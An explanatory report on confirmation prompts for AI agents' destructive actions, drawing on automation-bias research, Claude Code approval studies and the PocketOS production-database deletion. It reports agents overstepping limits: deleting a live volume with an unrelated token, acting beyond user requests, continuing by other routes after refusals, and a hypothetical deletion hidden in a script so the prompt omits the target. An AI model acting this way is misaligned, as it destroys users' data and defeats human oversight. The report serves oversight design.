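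These were students, and a wrong button press harmed nobody, but experienced pilots also follow false alerts. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the aircraft's alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, although they said in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

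In a 1998 study of simulated flights, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A team that asks a reviewer after an accident whether she looked at the volume's name should therefore treat her answer with caution.

### Adding the word "Verify"

Skitka's second experiment tested something close to a confirmation prompt. It involved 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Half of them saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. The researchers also varied the training, telling some students that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they had to, and teaching a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

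On average, participants followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Neither the word "Verify" nor the order to verify everything had a significant effect. Teaching people about the two errors reduced the average to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after the normal training and 3.31 after the order to verify. Participants who were taught about the errors still followed more than two in five wrong instructions, and the teaching did not reduce omission errors.

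Working in pairs made no significant difference either, which raises doubts about the two-person rule that Hawaii's emergency agency adopted after its false missile alert. But the pairs were poor independent checks, because both people saw the same aid and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. Skitka discusses social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone, as one reason a second person might not help. A second reviewer who has to approve separately, with her own information about the volumes, has less opportunity to rely on a colleague.

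### Attention, workload and reliability

Researchers long treated automation bias separately from complacency, which is poor monitoring of a machine that usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) combines the two in one theory based on attention. Complacency occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Checking a machine that is nearly always right brings little visible benefit, so people attend to whatever else needs them. This effect grows stronger as the machine becomes more consistently reliable. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and practice does not cure it.

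A reviewer who answers an agent's prompts while writing code is in this situation. She might still show automation bias if reviewing were her only task. Medical researchers have found it in people with a single task, such as reading mammograms with software that marks suspicious areas.

Later experiments point to three ways commission errors can happen, which correspond roughly to the three conditions for refusing a bad deletion. Some people don't fully check the other information, as when a reviewer never reads the volume's name. Others look at the contradictory information without taking it in. The rest notice it but discount it, like a reviewer who sees that "-test" is missing and assumes the agent has renamed the volume. A type-the-target prompt should help most with the first problem and perhaps somewhat with the second, but it gives reviewers no reason to stop discounting what they've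 seen.

Seeing a machine fail also affects how people check its later work more than seeing it succeed does. After an agent proposes one obviously wrong deletion, its reviewers will probably read the next few prompts closely. They have no such warning when an agent makes one subtle error after months of good work.

### Recent studies with AI advice

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies because earlier reviews had dealt mainly with traditional decision aids. Unlike a cockpit alert, which shows only a short message, a language model can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer.

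In a 2025 preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to receive language-model advice that was either sound in all six cases or deliberately wrong in three. Doctors scored about 85% with the sound advice and 73% with the flawed advice. All of them had been trained to use AI and evaluate its output critically, and they were free to ignore the advice. The trial was small and had no group working without advice, so part of the gap may reflect correct advice that the second group didn't get.

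*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people answered reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. The researchers included a group without AI and secretly controlled whether the AI assistant was right. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Rewards and feedback on each answer did not remove the pattern.

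The basic result from the flight simulator therefore also holds for people using language models. But the people tested were looking for an answer to a question, while someone reviewing a deletion has to judge an action the agent has already prepared. Her task may be easier, because she only has to say yes or no, or harder, because the agent may have read files she hasn't.

### Why people miss rare errors

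The better an agent is, the fewer bad proposals its reviewers see, and rarity alone makes people more likely to miss what they are looking for. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a target in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed the target 7% of the time when it appeared in half of the images. When it appeared in only 1% of them, they missed it 30% of the time, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

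Psychologists distinguish two possible reasons. People might become worse at telling a target from harmless objects, which would be a loss of sensitivity. Or they might tell them apart as well as before but demand more evidence before reporting one, which is a shift in their criterion. Applied to confirmation prompts, a standard model of such decisions gives:

catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false rejection rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

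Here d′ is the reviewer's sensitivity, c is her criterion (higher when she is more reluctant to refuse), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns each result into a probability. The false rejection rate is the share of safe actions she refuses.

If an agent asks for approval of 1,000 deletions, 5 of them harmful, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 3 and a neutral criterion of 0 refuses 93% of the harmful deletions and 6.7% of the safe ones, or about 67 deletions that somebody wanted. Suppose colleagues complain and she becomes more reluctant to refuse, which raises her criterion to 1. She then refuses only about 6 safe deletions, but she catches only 69% of the harmful ones, even though her ability to tell the two apart hasn't changed.

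Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see whether people's criterion or their sensitivity changes when targets are rare. The criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift is probably smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

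The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. People who review deletions seldom get such immediate feedback, so the effect on them may be smaller than in these experiments.

A lapse of attention can also cause a miss. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) recorded how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

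The rarity of each kind of error also matters. The baggage-screening game Airport Scanner has given researchers about 200 million trials, and players gave the least priority to the items that appeared least often, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who often rejects an agent's badly formed commands may still be unprepared if it proposes deleting a live database, which she has never seen it do.

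Most remedies have had disappointing results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and other researchers later tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of searches in which targets were frequent and searchers received feedback improved detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms. The evidence on slowing people down is mixed, since Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which a forced delay reduced the shift in criterion.

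The miss rates don't carry over to deletion prompts, because a volume's name is not hidden in a cluttered picture, and someone who looks at the right line will see it. The shift in criterion is more likely to carry over, since it concerns how much doubt a person needs before saying no.

### When the reviewer has no name of her own

Automation bias and rarity make a reviewer less likely to question the agent's choice. Typing the target's name could in principle protect her anyway, as molly-guard protects an administrator who types the hostname from memory. But that protection depends on an independent intention, a view of what the target should be that she formed without the agent. The argument runs as follows:

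1. The software can detect a wrong target only if the typed name comes from somewhere other than the prompt.
2. A person who starts a deletion herself has usually decided what to delete, so she has a name or at least a description to draw on.
3. A person who asks an agent for a result, such as a tidier cloud account, may never have decided which volumes should go.
4. She then has only the displayed name to type, and it will match whatever the agent chose.

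If these premises hold, a reviewer can copy the name without a single error and delete the wrong volume.

The hospital trials support the premise about people who start an action themselves, because re-entry reduced near misses among clinicians who had a patient in mind. The argument depends mostly on the premise about people who ask only for a result, and how often that premise holds will vary. Someone who tells an agent to delete "orders-prod-test" has an independent intention, even though the agent prepares the command. Someone who asks it to clean up old test data may have such an intention for some volumes but not others.

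An engineer who created both of the shop's volumes knows that the live orders are in "orders-prod". If a colleague asked her which volume to remove, she would say "orders-prod-test" at once. But if a prompt displays "orders-prod" and has her copy it, she will use this knowledge only if she stops to think about what she's typing. If the prompt instead hides the name and asks which volume the team wants to delete, she will type "orders-prod-test", and the software will detect that this doesn't match the agent's target, even if she trusts the agent.

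A colleague who joined the team on Monday has been told only that the test data should be deleted. She reads the agent's explanation that it is removing the test volume, copies "orders-prod" correctly from the prompt, and approves. Nothing in the name contradicts anything she knows. If the prompt hid the name, she would have to find it elsewhere. If she copies it from the agent's last message, the software will report a match, but only because both names came from the agent. If she opens the list of volumes in the cloud account, she will see both "orders-prod" and the test volume, and may well ask somebody about the difference.

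Copying the name slowly may, however, be enough to make her check that list. Typing it takes a few seconds, and "prod" is an odd ending for a test volume. The Silverlight experiment partly supports this, because retyping made more people notice a fake publisher's name that they had not chosen themselves.

However, the participants already knew how to spell "Microsoft", so they could spot the problem by looking closely. The new colleague has no correct name to compare with "orders-prod". Typing it helps her only if it makes her curious enough to look further, and the Silverlight experiment did not measure whether anyone did that. The reply is therefore stronger for the engineer who knows the system, because she only needs to notice what she is typing.

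The argument is an inference from how the software works and from experiments on other tasks, none of which had people retype a deletion target that an agent had chosen wrongly. An experiment could test it directly by comparing clicking with typing, with half of the participants choosing the volume themselves and an agent choosing it for the rest. If the argument is right, typing should outperform clicking by a wider margin among those who chose for themselves. Equal margins would suggest that typing works mainly by making people look.

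### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

If the reviewer has no view of her own, a designer can make her form one before she sees the machine's choice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to choose ingredient swaps that would reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals. In one design, people chose before they saw the AI's choice and could then change their answer. In another, they had to wait while the AI appeared to be working. In a third, they saw its suggestion only if they asked for it.

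Taken together, the three designs reduced overreliance (accepting wrong suggestions) compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs also worked better for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so they may help least with the reviewers who most need them.

Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. For *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-ray images with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the tool less useful, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They took no longer over the task, despite the extra step. With only 19 participants, these results need repeating.

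For the shop, deciding first would mean asking "Which volume should go?" before showing the agent's choice. As with the hidden-name prompt, the engineer who created both volumes would give an answer that exposed the agent's mistake. The new colleague would have to look the volumes up, which takes time but shows that she didn't know enough to approve the deletion. Deciding first is also likely to produce more false rejections. An engineer may remember a volume's old name, or not know that the team has since moved its data, and her answer will then differ from the agent's correct choice.

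### Accountability

Aviation Today lists diffusion of responsibility among the possible causes of automation bias. People feel less responsible for a task they share with a computer, much as they do when they share it with other people. The first flight-simulator experiment fits this explanation, because students who felt they could hand responsibility to the aid made more errors of both kinds. That is only a correlation, and students who had just followed bad instructions may have been looking for an excuse for their errors.

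Holding people accountable for the result has had mixed effects. Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on some of their pilots and found no significant change in performance. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The results may differ because professional pilots already feel as accountable as an experimenter can make them.

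Many companies record who approved each deletion. On this evidence, that record will do little to make a reviewer check the target if she sees the agent as the one making the decision. It may do more if she knows beforehand that she will have to explain why she believed the target was right, because she can prepare for that only by checking the target.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls "automation bias", and disregard or override that output. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, the article also generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone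 acts on it.

These duties cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of critical infrastructure. They would not normally cover an agent that tidies a shop's cloud storage. The duties also don't apply yet, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

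The article does not require a confirmation prompt or any other particular design. A provider that relied on awareness alone could cite little evidence beyond the modest gain from Skitka's training.

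## How people answer approval prompts from AI agents

In 2026, Anthropic published figures on how people answer approval prompts from its coding agent, Claude Code, and independent researchers ran experiments and surveys on similar prompts. This evidence is more direct than findings from flight simulators and reasoning puzzles, but most of it covers commands in general, only some of which delete anything.

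### What the prompts show and how often they appear

A coding agent edits files and runs shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A typical prompt shows the command and lets the user approve it, approve it and turn off similar prompts, or refuse it.

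The command in an approval prompt can be hard to read even when its effect is simple. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after a user asked it to replace one word in one file. The prompt showed a one-line script that checks whether the file exists, prints an error if it doesn't, makes the replacement, and then searches the file for both words. The user had to work out from the code that only one word would change.

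How often prompts appear depends on the product and its settings. Zhong and colleagues compared six coding agents and found that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot ask by default before editing a file in the user's project folder, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor do not. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products ask for approval during a task. It says that a single request, such as restructuring a program's login code, can trigger dozens of prompts in Claude Code, but it reports no count. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the number of prompts at dozens or hundreds a day, but it gives no measured distribution.

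### Approval rates of 93% and 97%

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rate can't show how much each explanation contributes, because the 3% of prompts that users refuse could include all of the harmful ones or none.

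The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Refusals fell by more than half, from 70 to 30 per 1,000. People may have become less careful, but the agent may also have made fewer bad proposals, or different people may have been answering. The approval rate also leaves out actions that ran without a prompt. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

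The 39% figure shows that users don't defer to the agent on everything, but rejecting a plan is a different decision from denying a permission prompt. A user may agree with the goal and want another approach, so a rejection need not mean that the plan was harmful. A plan also arrives before the work starts, when the user is still thinking about the task, whereas a permission prompt often interrupts them while they are doing something else.

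### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic also measured how often people caught dangerous commands planted among ordinary ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment the researchers had set up, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

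Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused a dangerous command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

The catch rate fell by more than two-thirds within a session. Habituation predicts a decline, though this one was steeper than in the app-store experiment. But repetition during the session can't be the main reason the catch rate was low, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have brought the habit from other software or had reasons not to care.

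Some of the decline may also come from differences between testers. Anthropic does not say whether the timing of the planted command was random, or how many testers had already answered 50 prompts when it appeared. If the timing depended on how the session went, those testers may have worked fast and read little from the start.

The rate at which the testers refused safe commands is also missing. A person who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have caught the same share of dangerous commands. The testers probably did better than that, since Claude Code users in general refuse only 3% of prompts. If the testers refused safe commands at that rate, the signal-detection model used earlier for rare errors gives a sensitivity of about 0.8, meaning some ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones, and a criterion of about 1.5, meaning a strong reluctance to refuse anything. This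 estimate is rough because the 3% comes from different people doing their own work.

### What the testers had to lose

The testers' own data was not at risk. Someone who reads every word of a dangerous command may still approve it, reasonably assuming that it can't hurt anything in an environment set up by a research company. In the experiment by Busse and colleagues, having even a few cents at stake made people more careful, and an engineer with a live customer database has far more reason to check a command before approving it.

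On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. It is hard to say which influence was stronger. Anthropic reports only whether each tester approved, not what they remembered of the command, so the study, unlike the Silverlight experiment, can't distinguish testers who overlooked the danger from those who noticed it and approved anyway.

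Because each tester saw only one planted command, the results also can't show whether some people are dependable reviewers. One tester in seven might catch nearly every dangerous command while the rest catch almost none, or every tester might catch about one in seven. Selecting reviewers could help a team only in the first case.

The prompts were also ordinary permission prompts with no added friction, so the 13.6% applies to routine approvals during a coding session. A rare prompt that looked different might work better.

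Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it sells Claude Code and published the study to support replacing most permission prompts with its own automated check. It made that check the default on several plans in August 2026. This interest doesn't justify dismissing a study with more than a thousand participants, but outside researchers should repeat it. None of the independent studies described below repeats it.

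### The classifier's answers to the same commands

The automated check, called auto mode, uses a language model as a classifier to allow or block each command. Anthropic ran it on the same planted commands, and it blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%). It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it had allowed. By subtraction, auto mode and the testers both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

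| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check. If they had reviewed only the commands that the classifier allowed, they would have caught 6 of the 116 it had wrongly allowed, raising the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

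Anthropic said in March that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. This accounts for part of its advantage, because the explanations can't influence its decision the way they might influence a human reviewer's. The classifier also isn't subject to fatigue, and its block rate in the tester study stayed flat however long the session had lasted.

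Auto mode can block the kind of error in the "orders-prod" example. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a shared computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block such a command because the user never named that target.

The planted commands were clearly dangerous, however, and real errors can be subtler. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed about 9 (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's employees. The tester study does not report a false-rejection rate for the classifier or for the people.

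*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites AmPermBench, a stress test built by other researchers, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the agent's authority when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to share data, and a language model graded the harm in each. The agent did something at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database, without an explicit request from the user, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

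This comparison is weaker evidence than the tester study, because nobody assigned users to a mode at random. People who approve commands by hand may do so because they work on riskier systems. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions more often for trivial reasons, the share with serious harm would be lower in auto mode even if that mode were no safer.

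Anthropic does not recommend the classifier for everything in either account. In the August announcement, it still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which would include deleting "orders-prod". This advice relies on careful review, which most of the testers did not provide.

### Unread and uninformative prompts

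A person can approve a harmful command because they didn't read the prompt, or because the prompt didn't contain the information they needed. The planted commands in the tester study were clearly dangerous, so the study mostly concerns people who didn't read or didn't care. Reports of real accidents include more cases where the prompt lacked that information.

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that had destroyed, corrupted or leaked files, or that had a flaw that could lead to this. They judged that the user's part in reviewing actions had contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports. In 80 of the 105, users had let actions run automatically, so they had no prompt to read. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Six reports are in both groups.

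Users turning prompts off was a more common factor than unclear prompts. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to users having to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In one report, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The analysis has no category for a clear prompt that the user approved without reading. People who describe an accident in public may not remember what the prompt displayed, or may not want to admit that they ignored it. The reports also leave out accidents that a prompt prevented, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of potential accidents prompts prevent.

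One of the unclear prompts asked for approval to run "python3 setup.py". This looks like a routine command for installing software, but it runs whatever code "setup.py" contains, which the prompt doesn't display. The shop's agent could do the same by writing its deletion into a file called "cleanup.py" and asking to run "python3 cleanup.py". The prompt would not include the name "orders-prod", so an engineer could read all of it and still not know which volume she was about to delete, unless she opened the file. A delay or a brighter colour would not help her, because she had already read the whole prompt.

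### Adding the missing information

In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of including more of the relevant facts in prompts. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into "report.csv", and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the problem is visible only in the file's history.

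The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. The first showed a short description of the action, and the second added the exact details of the command. The third also included the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but combined the relevant ones into a statement of the action's consequence, such as that the attachment came from the full invoice data. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions.

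| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact command details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts with stated consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

People shown the short description spent a median of 16 seconds on each decision, plenty of time to read a brief prompt, and still approved more than half of the harmful requests. They often couldn't have recognised the harm, because some violations were visible only in the details of the command and others only in the agent's earlier steps, and their interface showed neither.

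Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the consequence reduced harmful approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the true effect could be zero. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either the log or the statement.

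People who saw more information also refused more legitimate requests. In the signal-detection model, volunteers were better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones with the stated consequence than with the short description (sensitivity rose from about 1.3 to 1.8), but they were also more inclined to refuse any request (the criterion fell from about 0.75 to 0.2).

Even with the short description, the volunteers caught 45% of harmful requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers, although the harm was much harder to see. The volunteers only had to review requests, and half of the requests were harmful. Hossain and colleagues note that professional reviewers who rarely meet a violation may behave differently. Their groups were also small, and they didn't preregister their analysis, so their results are better evidence about which information helps than about how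 many harmful requests a team would catch.

### When the prompt is plain and the user has set the rules

Yan's own experiment used prompts that described each action in everyday language. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other 7, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet, went beyond those tasks.

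One group, which answered a prompt for every action, refused 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They did much better than the participants in the tester study, and the plain descriptions may have helped. But they answered only 18 prompts, and more than a third of those concerned something they hadn't asked for. Unrequested actions also aren't always harmful. Most of the group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have welcomed it.

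For a second group, a language model screened the actions first. It allowed 8 necessary actions without a prompt and sent the other 10, including all 7 unrequested ones, to the participants. This group approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw all 18 prompts. Reducing the number of prompts had no visible benefit, although 18 may be too few to cause fatigue.

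A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions. Seventeen of the 29 people prompted about the permanent deletion approved it, compared with 28 of 78 in the other two groups combined.

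These approval rates overstate the difference, because people who had chosen "never" for a category got no prompts about it and so had no chance to refuse. But when actions that the rules allowed or blocked automatically are included, 60% of unrequested actions went ahead in the group with rules, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve each action. Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules, without random assignment, but the gap was just as visible among the participants assigned at random.

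The experiment doesn't show why people with rules approved more. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. The participants noticed no loss of protection, and all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

Before the simulated day began, participants said how they wanted the assistant to handle some of the same actions. In the group with rules, 56 prompts were for an unrequested action that the participant had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the action as part of a trip, and others may not have read the prompt. They are unlikely to have misunderstood the action, since they had already judged it once.

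### What developers say they do

Surveys can show which prompts developers believe they read, but not how often they catch harmful actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the figure ranged from 21% for reading sensitive files, such as those containing passwords, to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

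Among developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Approving a command requires predicting what it will do, whereas a code reviewer can study a finished change for as long as necessary. However, developers who inspect code changes line by line reported approving destructive commands without close review less often.

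In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear about and how many prompts they approve. The survey can't show whether developers learned of the problems before or after they began approving actions this way. Approving without close review can also be sensible when the action is familiar and carries little risk.

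Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one description of how they handle requests. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. About a third (31.8%) said they check which file the request names, and a third had become less careful over time.

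Of the practitioners surveyed, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 23.4% said they would never let an agent delete anything. These answers are hard to reconcile with the tester study, in which people approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. The practitioners may have overstated their care, or they may be more careful with their own files than the testers were with someone else's. People can also take extra care with a deletion only if they recognise it, which is hard with a command like "python3 cleanup.py".

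One interviewee asks the agent to explain a proposed deletion and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete the item themselves. They then have to find and select the target without relying on the agent's command, and may notice that it is the wrong one. Another said that with three hours left to deliver something, they would test the result without reading anything.

Refusing a command doesn't always prevent its effect. The interviewee who prefers to do deletions personally had refused several of an agent's requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. Salerno and colleagues point out that an agent may find a legitimate alternative after a refusal, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether this one had respected the limits. A study that counts refusals would record each of these refusals as a success, even if the agent had bypassed it.

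### No test of typing the target

None of these agent studies tested prompts that require people to type the target or a fixed word before approving. The closest evidence comes from experiments such as the Silverlight one.

A type-the-target prompt would also work poorly for a command such as "python3 cleanup.py", because the software can't get the target's name from the command. If the prompt had the engineer type "cleanup.py" instead, she would copy it correctly without learning anything about "orders-prod".

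## Where to require confirmation, when it is worth its cost, and what can replace it

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The data was on a volume at Railway, a cloud hosting provider, which carried out the deletion in nine seconds without a confirmation step.

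### The PocketOS deletion

The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, says the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume. It looked for a token, a string that lets a program log in, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes.

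The agent then sent Railway's API one request, containing the operation name "volumeDelete" and an identifier beginning "3d2c42fb". The request didn't include the volume's name or the word "production", so a prompt that displayed the whole command would have given a reviewer almost no way to recognise which volume would be deleted.

When Crane asked why, the agent said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A language model's account of its own behaviour may not match what caused it, but the shop's agent makes the same kind of error when it confuses a live volume with a test volume.

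Railway's web dashboard already had some safeguards for deleting a volume. Abdelwahab explains in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* that only administrators could do it, and that those who had set up two-factor authentication had to pass that check. They could then undo the deletion for 48 hours. Deletion through the API required only a valid token and took effect immediately.

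The code in that post also has an unsafe default. It deletes a volume immediately if the request specifies no delay or is missing the user's identity or the record of the change. Requests with missing information should get more protection than complete ones, but here they get less.

Another customer had already lost a database through this gap. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, described two conflicting volumes that stopped a database from starting. The customer used the same API operation to delete one of them, but chose the one with the live data. The account does not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the API bypassed the dashboard's 48-hour safeguard.

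### Railway's account and its changes

Railway and Crane disagree about the backups and the token. Crane wrote that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data and that the latest one he could recover was three months old. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that the API call had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps copies elsewhere in case of disaster. Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), which reproduces Crane's announcement of 27 April.

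Crane also complained that every token had full power over an account. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits that Railway's website made it easiest to create a broad one. Both may be partly right, since Abdelwahab lists tokens that restrict a program to one workspace, project or environment, but none that a customer could create just for managing domains. Apps from other companies can get more specific permissions.

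Railway responded by extending its 48-hour undo period to API deletions, as its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. The changelog explains the need for the delay by contrasting agents with people: "A human hesitates before a bad command." However, Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw.

### An approval that the agent cannot supply

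A confirmation prompt on a web page holds back a request until the user confirms, but a program can bypass it by sending the same request straight to the API. Similarly, a coding agent's prompts cover only commands that go through that agent's software. A rule in the API applies to requests from every source, including the dashboard, scripts and agents.

The API also needs a way to tell a person's approval from a program's. A token identifies an account but not who is using it. The deletion request carried a valid token, although Mondaq, in a legal commentary on the case, calls it unauthenticated, and Railway's software treated it like any other request from that account.

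Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. Typing the name doesn't meet his condition, because an agent can look up the name and put it in a request, or type it into the dashboard if it operates a web browser.

An approval counts as human only if the agent can't produce it itself. Whether a method qualifies depends on what the agent can access. A code sent by email offers no protection if the agent can read the inbox. A security key that someone has to touch is much better, as is a phone that the agent's computer can't control.

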